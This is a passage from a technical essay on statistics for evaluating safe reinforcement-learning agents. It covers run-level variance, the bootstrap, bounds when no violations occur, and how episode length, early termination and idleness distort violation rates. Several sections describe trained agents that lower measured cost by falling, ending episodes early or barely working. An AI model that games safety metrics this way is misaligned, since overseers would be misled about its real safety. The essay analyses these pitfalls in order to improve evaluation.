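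Episodes aren't fully independent either, because all the episodes of one training run share a policy. If that policy cuts corners, it cuts them in every episode. Retraining can change the outcome a good deal: between repeated sets of Tetteh and Fleming's driving runs, the share of very costly episodes differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) splits the variance of an average into parts for seeds, environments and single trajectories. With only runs and equally long episodes, m runs of k episodes each give

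$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\rho) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mk},$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs, and σ_ep that of episodes within a run. Treating all mk episodes as independent divides the first part by mk instead of m. Here is the effect if σ_run is 0.01 and σ_ep is 0.03:

| Test data | Standard error | Standard error if all episodes were independent |
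|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 100 episodes each | 0.0060 | 0.0018 |
| 3 runs, 1,000 episodes each | 0.0058 | 0.0006 |
| 30 runs, 10 episodes each | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |

Running ten times as many test episodes barely improves the estimate, although it makes the incorrect standard error much smaller. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 training runs more than halves the true error, but training takes most of the compute.

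### Resampling runs, then episodes

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. For a violation rate, the resampling should follow the structure of the log:

1. From the m training runs, draw m with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn run, draw as many episodes as it has, again with replacement. Keep each episode's C and T together.
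3. Divide the sum of all drawn costs by the sum of all drawn lengths.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval.

Comparing two agents requires carrying out the first three steps for both in each repetition and recording the difference. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses this two-stage scheme, with success scores instead of violation rates, to compare two ways of training agents on multi-step tasks.

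Including training runs in the resampling can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, trained its models with five seeds and tested them on household data. For one effect of 0.0037, averaging over the seeds and resampling only the households gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

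The scheme needs changing if every trained policy faces the same test layouts, because a layout that is hard for one policy is probably hard for the others. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) handles such a design by drawing seeds and tasks independently and keeping the score for each combination. Tetteh and Fleming tested every driving policy on the same 50 scenarios and resampled only the training runs, so their intervals for differences in rates account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of scenarios.

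Resampling should keep the conditions the designer chose fixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which gives guidance on testing agents that operate a computer, resamples scenarios and repeated attempts within each application but not the applications themselves, because people selected them. Similarly, for a robot tested in light and dense traffic, episodes should be resampled separately within each traffic level.

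The bootstrap works poorly with three runs. If only the runs are resampled, 1 in 27 repetitions (3.7%) draws the safest run all three times. A 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of repetitions, so its lower end is the safest run's rate and, for the same reason, its upper end is the most dangerous run's rate. Rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, for example, give an interval of 0.01 to 0.03. If runs' rates vary symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

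A t interval, built from the mean and standard deviation of the per-run rates, is more cautious here. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between n runs. For n = 3, t is 4.30, so the same three rates give 0.02 ± 0.025, or 0 to 0.045 after cutting off the impossible negative part. The interval assumes that rates are roughly normally distributed between runs, and three values are too few to confirm this. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default and the t interval where the data fit its assumptions. That advice suits the 30 runs in its example, but with three runs the bootstrap has only three values to resample, which makes its interval too narrow.

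### When the log contains no violations

If no episode contains a violation, every resample consists of zeros and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. A bound has to come from another argument. If each of n independent trials has probability p of a violation, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

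The upper bound on the violation rate depends on whether steps or episodes count as trials. Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each without a violation. Treating each step as a trial gives a bound of 3/100,000 = 0.00003 per step, which is unjustified because the steps are not independent. Treating each episode as a trial gives a bound of 3/100, so up to 3% of episodes could contain a violation.

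Converting the 3% into a per-step bound requires an assumption about how many steps of a bad episode can be unsafe. If all of them can be, the per-step rate could be as high as 0.03, a thousand times the unjustified bound. If the task limits an episode to ten unsafe steps, the bound is 0.03 × 10/1,000 = 0.0003. To bring the bound on the share of bad episodes below 0.1%, a tester needs 3,000 episodes with no unsafe states.

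The 3,000 episodes must all be different, because a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action behaves the same way each time it runs a scenario with fixed traffic. Tetteh and Fleming confirmed this by repeating episodes. Running 50 such scenarios twice therefore still counts as only 50 trials.

The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the episodes. A claim about the training method has to be based on a count of training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses such a count for an event unrelated to safety, whether a newly trained agent usually reaches a certain phase of its task. When none of 50 runs does, its 95% interval for the probability is 0 to 7.1%, slightly wider than the 6% given by 3/n because the interval is two-sided. For three runs, 3/n equals 1 and is useless, but the exact formula gives an upper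 bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63, so three clean training runs are compatible with a method that produces an unsafe policy more than half the time.

### What a comparison of three runs can show

A permutation test makes the limit easy to see. Tetteh and Fleming trained racing agents with and without a "confidence gate", which reduces the image model's effect on the reward when its scores are ambiguous. These were the episodic costs at the end of training:

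| | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gate | 23.15 | 44.21 | 24.12 | 30.5 |
| Without gate | 53.89 | 23.37 | 43.23 | 40.2 |

The gate appears to cut the cost by a quarter. If it had no effect, any three of the six costs would be equally likely to be in the top row. Six of the 20 possible choices, including the actual one, give a mean of 30.5 or lower, so the one-sided p-value is 6/20 = 0.30.

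Even a perfect result would not have helped much. Had the gate produced the three lowest costs, the p-value would have been 1/20 = 0.05, whether the gap between the groups was one unit or a thousand. In a two-sided test, the minimum is 0.10. For groups of n₁ and n₂ runs, the smallest one-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{n_1+n_2}{n_1},$$

which is 1/56 for five runs against three, and 1/252 for five against five.

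Multiple comparisons make this problem worse. Tetteh and Fleming report eight such tests. Six reach the lowest p-value possible with so few runs when each run's score is its average over the last ten epochs, but only three do when the score comes from the final epoch alone. The textbook advises correcting for the number of tests, for example by the Bonferroni method, which divides the 0.05 threshold by that number, giving about 0.006 for eight tests. None of the eight could have met this threshold, whatever the data, because none compared more than five runs with three.

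Some papers instead rely on whether every seed favours the same method. *How Much, Then Where* gives as its strongest evidence that all nine of its combinations of seed and environment agree. If the nine were independent, they would all favour a given method by chance in 1 case out of 512. With one environment and three seeds, this would happen in 1 case out of 8.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference on small samples in this field, and dates from a time when most studies used three to ten runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs to see how far off published scores might be. They found that one algorithm was probably better than another with a higher published score. They recommend reporting bootstrap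 intervals, though they note that these are too narrow with three runs, and advise against significance tests because pass-or-fail results are easily misread. An interval for the difference between two agents is more informative than a p-value, but it doesn't make up for having too few runs.

They also recommend summarising performance by the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of scores so that a few outliers don't dominate. This suits reward better than safety, because applying it to violation rates would drop the runs with the most violations. If one training run in five produces a dangerous policy, a safety report should include it.

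*CRAX*, a more recent paper, reports how uncertainty changes with the number of seeds, using eight methods each trained with 20 seeds on eight tasks. Averaged over reward and cost, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs gave similar results by chance. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent. *CRAX* uses ten seeds for its main results, but the interval is still about ±30% of the mean on the hardest tasks.

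Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement-learning post-training, estimates that, given the variation between its own runs, establishing a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method and a gain of 2 points takes about 100. Both figures fit a common rule of thumb that an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two methods requires training each one about 16(σ/δ)² times, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If violation rates have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 64 runs per method. With three runs per method, the difference would have to be at least 0.023 to have the same 80% chance of being detected.

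## Comparing agents whose episodes differ in length

If one robot's episodes last 50 steps and another's last 500, the per-step violation rate ρ and the share of episodes with a violation can rank the robots' safety differently. Extra training runs narrow the interval around each measure, but they don't correct for the difference in episode length. To choose between the rankings, an analyst has to know what ended the short episodes.

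### Why an episode ends early

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being in a danger area at every step, whatever happened before. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps it averages 10 unsafe steps, so ρ = 0.01. Now suppose its episodes last only about 100 steps, either because the environment resets as soon as the robot enters a danger area, because the robot tips over (a failure that the cost function ignores), or because it reaches the door and completes the task. In each case the mean episodic cost is about 1 and ρ is still 0.01, so neither number shows whether the robot failed or completed the task.

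The rate stays at 0.01 only because the danger is the same at every step. In most tasks the danger varies from step to step, so the rate also depends on how episodes end.

If a violation ends the episode, the log omits the rest of that visit to the danger area. A robot that enters the danger area twice per 1,000 steps and stays for five steps each time has a ρ of 0.01. If the environment resets on entry, the log contains only the first step of each visit, and ρ falls to about 0.002, although the robot drives the same way as before.

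If an episode ends in a failure that isn't counted in ρ, the log is missing all the steps that would have followed. This raises ρ if those steps would have been safer than the earlier ones, and lowers it if they would have been more dangerous.

If success ends the episode, the log omits the idle time that would have followed and lowered ρ. A quick robot can therefore have a higher rate than a slow one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops, each of which ends the episode. In one of their tasks, the supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent that learns only to avoid stops stays away from the ground. Suppose a competent lander touches down after 200 steps and triggers a stop in 4% of its episodes, while a hovering one lasts about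 1,000 steps and triggers a stop in 10%. The hovering lander has half as many stops per step (0.0001 against 0.0002), although it triggers a stop two and a half times as often per episode.

Benchmarks differ in which of these endings they allow. In their paper on *SMARLA*, a system that monitors agents for safety violations, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) note that an unsafe state is often an end state, such as a collision. By contrast, in the speed-limit tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, breaking the limit adds a cost of 1 per step and the episode continues, while a fall ends the episode and adds no cost, according to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026).

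### When a violation ends the episode

If the first violation costs 1 and ends the episode, every episodic cost is either 0 or 1. The mean episodic cost is then the share of episodes with a violation, s, and dividing by the mean length gives

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\bar T}.$$

A low rate can therefore come from few violations or from long episodes. Here is a pair of agents for which the two measures disagree:

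| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a violation | 50% | 10% |
| Mean episode length | 500 | 50 |
| ρ | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Violations in 100,000 steps | 100 | 200 |
| Violations in 200 episodes | 100 | 20 |

Agent B looks twice as unsafe as agent A per step, but it violates the rule one-fifth as often per episode. If both agents carry parcels across the same room and B is faster, B is the better choice, because delivering 200 parcels leads to 20 violations instead of 100. If B's episodes are short because a tester set a lower time limit, its 10% per-episode figure is low mostly because it had less time to go wrong, and the per-step rates are the fairer comparison. If B usually tips over after 50 steps, neither measure is enough, because B rarely delivers anything.

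The same issue affects how large an improvement appears. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots with a backup controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Each episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. With ten seeds per robot, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had 255, 43 and 21 times as many falls during training as their method.

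Suppose a robot trained with PPO falls every 100 steps. In a million steps it has 10,000 episodes, each containing a fall. A method with 255 times fewer falls has 39. Nearly all its episodes run to the time limit, so there are only about 1,000, and about 4% contain a fall. The share of episodes with a fall has dropped by a factor of 26 rather than 255 because the episodes are about ten times longer. For training on a real robot, the number of falls is the better guide, because each one can break the hardware. Daneshmand and colleagues also assume that a backup controller, which PPO doesn't need, is already available.

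### When a fall keeps the cost low

Episodic cost can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one robot falls after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe, and another runs for the full 1,000 steps, 50 of them unsafe. With a cost limit of d = 25, the robot that falls passes and the other exceeds the limit. But the robot that falls is unsafe on 20% of its steps, four times the other's rate of 5%. If an operator set it back on its feet after each fall, it would have 200 unsafe steps and ten falls in 1,000 steps.

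Training can even encourage falls. Many safe-learning methods maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and raise λ while the cost is above its limit. Suppose each further step earns a reward of 2 and has a 50% chance of being unsafe, which adds a cost of 1, and λ has risen to 6. A step is then worth 2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1 on average. Another 100 steps would be worth −100, while falling would be worth 0 because no reward or cost follows it. Slowing down would be better still, but an agent may discover falling first.

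In some tasks, every episode runs to the time limit, so episodic cost and ρ always rank agents the same way. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium have no failure condition that could end an episode early, and neither do the speed-limit tasks for HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Comparisons need the episode length for robots that can fall, such as the one-legged Hopper.

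### The Hopper comparison

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on SafetyHopperVelocity, the speed-limit task for the Hopper. Two of the algorithms illustrate the problem: TRPO-Lag, which adjusts a multiplier λ as described above, and SAC-LB, which replaces the multiplier with a barrier term that grows steeply near the limit. The researchers trained each for ten million steps with three seeds and took the final figures from ten test episodes.

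| | TRPO-Lag | SAC-LB |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost after training | 15.1 | 369.33 |
| Return after training | 867.67 | 1,174.9 |
| ρ over the whole of training | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost curve than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Eckel and colleagues warn that short episodes can make the curve deceptively low, and that agents might learn to end episodes early. They conclude from their own metric, EMCC, that SAC-LB explored more safely in this phase. EMCC measures the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps relative to episode length.

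The warning about cost curves is sound. TRPO-Lag's rate over training was 0.17, almost seven times the 0.025 the limit allows in full-length episodes. If its mean episodic cost over the run had been exactly 25, its episodes would have averaged 25/0.17, or about 147 steps.

However, the results don't show that TRPO-Lag had the higher violation rate early on. Eckel and colleagues report ρ only for the whole of training, and by that measure TRPO-Lag was unsafe on less than a quarter as many steps as SAC-LB. TRPO-Lag could still have had the higher rate in the first third of training. If all of its about 1.7 million unsafe steps came in the first 3.33 million steps, its early rate was 0.51. SAC-LB had about 7.3 million unsafe steps, and if every step in the last two thirds was unsafe, its early rate was only 0.19. These assumptions are extreme, and reporting a separate rate for each phase would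 have made them unnecessary.

A reversal is very unlikely for the final policies. SAC-LB's episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so its final rate was at least 0.37. TRPO-Lag could match that rate only if its episodes lasted about 41 steps, and it would then have to earn its return of 868 at about 21 per step. Benchmark results for the same task suggest that no Hopper earns reward that fast. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists a highest return of 3,218 on this task, from an algorithm that ignores the speed limit. That algorithm's mean cost was 882, so its episodes averaged at least 882 steps and it earned at most 3.65 per step. At that pace, TRPO-Lag needed at least 238 steps to earn its return, so its final rate was at most 0.063.

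The same calculation helps with more recent results. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* also tested trained policies on the Hopper task with a limit of 25, and it reports return and cost but not episode length. PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a multiplier, had a return of 517 and a mean cost of 7.5. SAC-Lag, another multiplier method, had a return of 1,164 and a mean cost of 70. If PPO-Lag earned at most 3.65 per step, its episodes averaged at least 142 steps and its rate was at most 0.053. SAC-Lag's rate was at least 0.070, so PPO-Lag had the lower rate as well as the lower mean cost. However, PPO-Lag's rate could be anywhere from 0.0075 to 0.053, and calculating it exactly would require the mean episode length.

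### Episodes that stop at the cost limit

Some methods end episodes early on purpose. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end a training episode once its cost exceeds the limit, or at the first violation if the task allows none. The agent therefore spends no steps learning how to continue after breaking the constraint. The reward for ending this way has to be low enough, or the agent may prefer to end the episode early. Sun and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a low enough reward makes the best policy in the shortened task also the best policy in the original constrained task.

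If the same stopping rule applies during testing, it determines the score. OmniSafe's benchmark includes two algorithms of this type, with a cost limit of 25. In ten of their sixteen results on navigation tasks, the mean cost is exactly 25.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00. Without the rule, costs would vary between episodes, so the zero spread suggests that every test episode ended when its cost reached the limit.

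A policy that ignores safety would get the same score. On one of these tasks, in which a simulated car has to press buttons, ordinary PPO averaged a cost of 374 per 1,000-step episode, so its ρ was 0.374. With the stopping rule, it would reach a cost of 25 after about 67 steps. Its recorded cost would be 25.00, which meets the limit. The early-terminated version of PPO also scored 25.00 on this task. Its ρ could be as low as 0.025, if it took all 1,000 steps to reach the limit, or as high as ordinary PPO's 0.374.

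A low cost from these algorithms is more convincing when the return is high. On the speed-limit task for a humanoid robot, early-terminated PPO had a cost of 0.00 and a return of 6,321, close to PPO-Lag's 6,624. A policy whose episodes stopped after a few steps could not have earned that much. In general, a stopping rule that helps training should be switched off for testing, so every agent runs under the task's ordinary ending conditions.

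### Short episodes may never reach the danger

Episode length matters even if no episode ends in failure, because every episode begins in a start state, which is often safe. Suppose the first 50 steps are harmless because the robot starts in an empty corner, and every later step has a chance of 0.02 of being unsafe. Two agents behave identically, but a time limit ends one agent's episodes after 60 steps and the other's after 1,000:

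| | 60 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless steps | 50 | 50 |
| Steps with a chance of 0.02 | 10 | 950 |
| Expected unsafe steps | 0.2 | 19 |
| ρ | 0.0033 | 0.019 |

The agent with long episodes has nearly six times the violation rate, although both agents handle danger equally well. Dividing by steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because some steps are more dangerous than others.

The bias reverses if the start of an episode is the dangerous part. Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a crowded loading bay, and each of its first ten steps has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe, while each later step has a 0.001 chance. Then ρ is 0.0175 for episodes of 60 steps and 0.002 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

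*Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect in training. It divides states into secure states and dead ends, and proves that shortening episodes never reduces the expected number of visits to secure states. The paper therefore adjusts episode length during training to collect more useful experience. The theorem also means that, when agents are compared, a shorter time limit can improve an agent's safety record without any change in its policy.

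Ending an episode when the agent commits a violation also keeps the agent near its start. Sun and colleagues show this with an agent that moves at random through a simple two-dimensional world with lines of lava. When touching lava ends the episode, the agent covers a much smaller area than when it can walk through. They consider this the main difficulty of their approach, because the agent learns little about states it seldom reaches. A low violation count from such a run is also little evidence of how safe the agent would be in those states.

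### Reporting length beside the rate

The simplest remedy is to report ρ with the mean episode length and the share of episodes with a violation. These three figures also give the average number of unsafe steps in an episode with a violation, which is ρ times the mean length, divided by the share. For the room crossings, this is 0.02 × 100/0.5 = 4.

These three numbers don't reveal why the episodes ended, so a table should also give the percentage that ended in a violation, another failure, success or a time limit. For the pair in which one robot falls, it would look like this:

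| | Falling robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mean length | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 100% | 100% |
| Mean episodic cost | 20 | 50 |
| Episodes that end in a fall | 100% | 0% |

The last row prevents a reader from mistaking the lower episodic cost for better behaviour.

### Comparing over a common horizon

The next remedy is to compare agents over the same number of steps, H, called the horizon. In the example with the empty corner, counting only the first 60 steps of every episode gives both agents a ρ of 0.0033. The horizon should match the intended use. With H = 50, neither agent would have left the corner, so both would have a ρ of 0.

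Two rules are possible for an episode that ends before step H. The first is to count no unsafe steps after the episode ends. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* plots cumulative cost this way for 40 episodes per policy, keeping the curve flat once an episode ends. A flat curve can then mean that the robot is driving safely or that it is lying on the floor. The second rule is to reset the environment and continue until the agent has taken H steps in total. For H = 1,000, the falling robot has 20 unsafe steps under the first rule and 200 under the second, while the running robot has 50 under both.

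Stopping the count suits a robot that has nothing left to do after its task. Resetting suits one that will go straight on to another task, or that somebody will pick up and restart after a fall. The choice should be the same for all agents and stated in the report.

A statement about safety per episode is incomplete without a horizon. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, define safety as the probability that a run of T steps satisfies a given rule. They start with a policy whose probability of violation is at most ε, and train a new policy that is never more than α times as likely as the old one to choose any action. The new policy's probability of violation is then at most

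$$\varepsilon\,\alpha^{T}.$$

With ε = 0.1% and α = 1.01, the bound is 0.16% for 50 steps. For 1,000 steps, the formula gives a value above 1, which puts no limit on the risk. The real risk may grow more slowly, and Cloete and colleagues point out that the bound can be very conservative for long episodes, but a guarantee for 50 steps still doesn't apply to 1,000.

### The chance of a violation at each step

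A single rate can't show whether the danger comes early or late. For that, an analyst can plot the chance of a first violation at step t among the episodes that are still running and have had none so far:

$$\hat h_t = \frac{\text{episodes with their first violation at step } t}{\text{episodes still running at step } t \text{ with no earlier violation}}.$$

Statisticians call this a hazard curve. In the example with the empty corner, both agents' curves are at 0 for the first 50 steps and at 0.02 after that. One curve stops at step 60 and the other at step 1,000, but they are identical through step 60, so the plot shows that the two agents behave alike.

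With few episodes, the curve is very noisy. If 100 episodes are running and each has a 0.001 chance of a violation per step, a violation occurs about once in ten steps, so most single-step estimates are 0. Grouping the steps into blocks of 50 gives about five violations per block. The later blocks contain fewer episodes, so the plot should show how many are still running.

The curve has a bias that more data won't remove. Episodes that end in success leave the group, and they are often the easy ones. Suppose half of the layouts are easy, with a 0.001 chance of a violation per step, and the robot finishes them at step 100. The other half are hard, with a chance of 0.01 per step, and last 300 steps. The curve starts at 0.0055, the average of the two. It falls to 0.0036 by step 100, because many of the hard episodes have had their first violation and left the group. Then the robot completes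 the easy layouts, and the curve nearly triples to 0.01, although the risk in each layout hasn't changed.

This matters when an analyst uses the curve to calculate the probability of a violation by step H. The usual formula multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-\hat h_t\big).$$

For 300 steps, the formula gives 91%, but only 52% of the episodes contain a violation (9.5% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones). The formula treats the easy episodes as if they had continued past step 100 at the same risk as the hard ones.

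A plot less likely to mislead shows, at each step, the share of all started episodes that have had a violation by then and the share that have ended without one. Here the violation curve reaches 52% at step 300. Separate hazard curves for easy and hard layouts also work, if the log records each episode's layout type.

### Converting a rate to another horizon

If the chance of a violation is a constant h at every step, the probability of at least one in H steps is

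$$1-(1-h)^{H}.$$

With h = 0.001, the share of episodes with a violation is 4.9% when episodes last 50 steps and 63% when they last 1,000. Two papers that use these different lengths can therefore report very different shares for the same agent.

The conversion also makes agents A and B comparable. A violation ends their episodes, so ρ is an estimate of h, which is 0.001 for A and 0.002 for B. The probability of a violation is 4.9% for A and 9.5% for B over 50 steps, and 39% and 63% over 500 steps. If the chance of a violation at each step is constant, B is more likely than A to violate the rule over the same number of steps. B can still be safer per parcel if it needs only a tenth as many steps as A.

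The conversion is wrong if violations last for several steps and the analyst uses ρ as h. A robot with ρ = 0.02 that stays in a danger area for four steps at a time enters one about once in 200 steps. The formula with h = 0.02 gives an 87% probability of a violation in 100 steps. With h = 0.005, the chance per step of entering a danger area, it gives 39%.

The formula also fails if episodes differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose 10% of the layouts have a 0.01 chance of a violation per step and the rest are safe. The average chance per step is 0.001, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. But violations can only happen in the dangerous layouts, so the true chance is at most 10%.

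Results from safety monitors suggest that the chance of a violation often varies from step to step. At each step of an episode, the monitor SMARLA estimates the probability of a violation from the values the agent assigns to its possible actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that, on three standard problems, it accurately predicted violations about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms. If every step carried the same risk whatever had happened before, no monitor could predict which episodes would go wrong.

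A hazard curve is a direct check on the conversion. If the curve is flat and the layouts are similar, the conversion is reasonable within the range of the data, but it can't be checked beyond the longest episode in the log. Agent B's figure of 63% over 500 steps comes from episodes with a mean length of 50 steps. If the robot's surroundings become more dangerous after step 100, those episodes contain hardly any evidence of the change.

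## Reading the violation rate together with reward and task completion

A robot that hardly moves can run to the time limit in every episode without reaching the part of the room where the danger is. Its violation rate is then low. Its episode length doesn't reveal the problem either, because a good robot that stays on its feet also has long episodes. What is missing is how much of the task it did. Here are two agents with the same task and a time limit of 1,000 steps:

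| | Idle agent | Working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unsafe steps per episode | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks completed | 5% | 90% |
| ρ | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Unsafe steps per completed task | 20 | 2.2 |

The idle agent has a tenth of the working agent's violation rate and half its episodic cost, but nine times as many unsafe steps per completed task.

### How idleness lowers the rate

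Suppose the two agents are equally careful, so that 2% of either agent's steps near a hazard are unsafe. The working agent spends 100 of its 200 steps near hazards and averages 2 unsafe steps. The idle agent spends 50 of its 1,000 steps near hazards and averages 1. Meeting fewer hazards halves the numerator of ρ, and the extra harmless steps make the denominator five times as large. The rate therefore falls by a factor of ten with no difference in care. In general, if unsafe steps occur only near hazards,

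$$\rho = \frac{\text{steps near hazards}}{\text{all steps}} \times \frac{\text{unsafe steps}}{\text{steps near hazards}}.$$

Idleness lowers the left-hand fraction and better driving lowers the right-hand one, but ρ is only their product.

Harmless steps don't affect episodic cost, but it still falls when an agent meets fewer hazards. Dividing by the number of steps near hazards would give the two agents the same score. They are equally careful, but the score wouldn't show that one of them does almost no work.

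### Unsafe steps per completed task

If an agent completes a share s of its episodes, its number of unsafe steps per completed task is

$$\frac{\text{all unsafe steps}}{\text{completed tasks}} = \frac{\bar C}{s} = \frac{\rho\,\bar T}{s}.$$

C̄/s is the expected number of unsafe steps per completed task if somebody restarts the agent after every failure. When attempts are independent, the agent needs 1/s of them on average to succeed, and each adds an average of C̄ unsafe steps. To deliver 100 parcels, the idle agent needs about 2,000 attempts and has about 2,000 unsafe steps, while the working agent needs about 111 attempts and has about 222 unsafe steps.

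Assuming that retries are independent is a strong assumption. If a robot can't find its way around a particular shelf, it will fail there every time, so retrying won't deliver the parcel.

The number of unsafe steps per completed task is also noisy for the agents it is meant to identify. If 5 of 100 episodes succeed, the 95% interval for the completion rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the mean episodic cost of 1 were exact, the measure could be anywhere from 9 to 61.

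The number of unsafe steps per completed task also doesn't identify every idle agent. An agent that completes 5% of its tasks with only 0.1 unsafe steps per episode has 2 unsafe steps per completed task, slightly fewer than the working agent. If retries have no downside, it is the safer way to deliver a parcel. But it needs 20 attempts per delivery on average, so the completion rate has to be reported alongside the ratio.

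### How training produces idle agents

An agent under a cost limit can often meet it by giving up on the task, and some training methods push it that way.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot with two policies. A task policy steers it to the target, and a recovery policy, trained beforehand, takes over whenever the estimated danger exceeds a threshold. If an obstacle lies between the robot and the target, the task policy drives the robot towards the obstacle until the recovery policy turns it back, so it shuttles across the border of the risky zone. They found that the robot could stay stuck there even after training had converged. While it is stuck, each step on the safe side of the border lowers the violation rate ρ.

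An overcautious penalty can do the same. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained agents to walk through a grid of rooms to a goal. Each step inside certain cells had a cost of 1, and the limit was 5 per episode. In the two-room version, the agent trained with CPPO-PID, which adjusts the penalty by feedback control, got stuck in a corner. Girstl and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection against the costly cells. They suspect that many of the methods they tested also explored too little to find the way round.

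*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can end up barely moving when its incentive to finish is too weak. The robots must reach a target without entering an unsafe region, with at least a chosen probability p, at the lowest possible cost. Cost here is a running quantity such as energy, not a count of unsafe steps, but it gives the same incentive to stay put. On a Hopper task with p set to 0, the robot barely moved. It had the lowest cost of any setting but very rarely reached the target. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the target most of the time for a moderate extra cost.

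Sauté and CPPO, two of the methods they compared with their own, also had very low success rates. Pan and colleagues attribute this to how strictly these methods enforce a cost limit, which makes them too conservative when every step has a cost. The method that Pan and colleagues propose still had the lowest costs, even though Sauté and CPPO so often failed to finish the task.

### Racing cars that complete no stage

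The driving study by Tetteh and Fleming includes a task on which every agent is close to idle. In FormulaOne-L2, a simulated racing car has 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, to follow a walled track through seven stages. The track has 200 barriers, most densely placed around the stage goals, and each step in contact with a barrier or wall has a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming tested a total of 20 training runs across six methods, for 50 episodes each. No car completed a stage in any of these 1,000 episodes.

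The table gives each method's averages, excluding one run that had saved only its untrained policy. CPO is an older constrained method, and the last three methods add a bonus to the reward based on how an image-and-text model scores the scene. Net progress is how much closer the car got to its current goal. The last two columns divide the cost by the distance columns.

| Method | Path length | Net progress | Episodic cost | Cost per unit of path | Cost per unit of progress |
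|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 | 60 | 149 |
| PPO-Lag | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 | 17 | 73 |
| Image bonus and multiplier term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 22.6 | 11 | 41 |
| Image bonus | 1.91 | 0.57 | 21.6 | 11 | 38 |
| Image bonus, multiplier term and confidence gate | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 | 7 | 40 |

Across the six methods, cost correlates with path length at 0.978 and with net progress at 0.991. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this task largely reflects less movement and doesn't establish safer control.

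They add that PPO and PPO-Lag account for much of this relationship, and the table supports this. Without those two, the correlations fall to about 0.09 for path length and 0.48 for progress, although four points are too few to establish much. Across the 950 single episodes of trained policies, the correlations are only 0.38 and 0.33.

Distance also can't fully explain PPO's cost. PPO's cars drove about two and a half times as far as those with the confidence gate, but had 22 times the cost. They may have driven more recklessly, and they may also have got to the crowded stretches near the stage goals, which cars that stop early never reach. The averages can't separate these explanations.

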